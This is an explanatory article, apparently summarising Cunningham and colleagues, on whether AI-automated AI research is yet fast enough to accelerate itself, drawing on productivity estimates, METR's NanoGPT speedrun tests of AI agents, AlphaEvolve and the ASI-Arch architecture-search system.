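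Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff now report a 4x speed-up. If that figure is right and the whole speed-up came from those 16 points, each point added about 9%. Reaching 15% a point would have required about a ninefold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

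Their conclusion is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. If software efficiency has really been growing 10x a year, as Ho guesses, the same calculation puts the threshold at about 7% a point, and 9% would exceed it. But the 4x productivity gain behind that 9% is probably too high. A doubling over 16 points would be only 4.4% a point, below either threshold. People's productivity is also only one part of research effort, which depends on experiments too. The feedback is probably still too weak to sustain acceleration, but the margin could be small. Laboratories could settle much of the doubt with a few figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

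### Small tested improvements or new designs

Automated research should do best where a computer can check an idea quickly and with little compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect it to help more with making models run efficiently than with inventing architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. This fits a typical early success, in which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

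METR tested how far this kind of search can go by giving AI agents the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in the shortest time, and letting them spend increasing amounts on computing. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Improvements made by people cost more at first, about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents seem to have found the easy improvements and then struggled to find harder ones.

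Even a rapid series of small gains can reach a limit. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. In training, the parts that AI can't improve also limit the gain from those it can. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", with fast progress while AI works through one kind of problem and slower progress until it can tackle another.

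AI has also begun to design model architectures. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system of AI agents that proposes a design, writes the code, trains a small model and uses the result to choose what to try next. It ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 hours of GPU time, an average of about 11 hours each. The team reports 106 new linear-attention designs that beat earlier ones. With linear attention, the computation needed to process a text grows in proportion to the text's length instead of the square of its length.

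A new architecture isn't necessarily a large advance, and ASI-Arch's successful designs mostly rearranged familiar components, such as gates that control how much information passes through. Like the speedrun, the tests used small models, so the search could have discarded designs that would work well at large scale or kept some that would work poorly. So far, ASI-Arch is better evidence that AI can automate the search for moderate improvements than that it can find an advance as large as the transformer.

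The paradigm tax would also lead an AI laboratory seeking quick results to choose refinements of the transformer. These let AI keep using everything it has learned from human writing, while a completely new method makes much of that knowledge less useful. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a system built for narrow improvements might still come across something much bigger, such as a way to learn from far less data.

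The evidence so far suggests that AI progress comes mostly from many small improvements, which rivals with good AI of their own can find at about the same time. That would change if AI became good at judging which untested designs will work at full scale. A project with such AI and enough chips to act on its judgments could find rare, large advances more often than its rivals. Those rivals would have trouble reproducing the results even after learning what the project had built.
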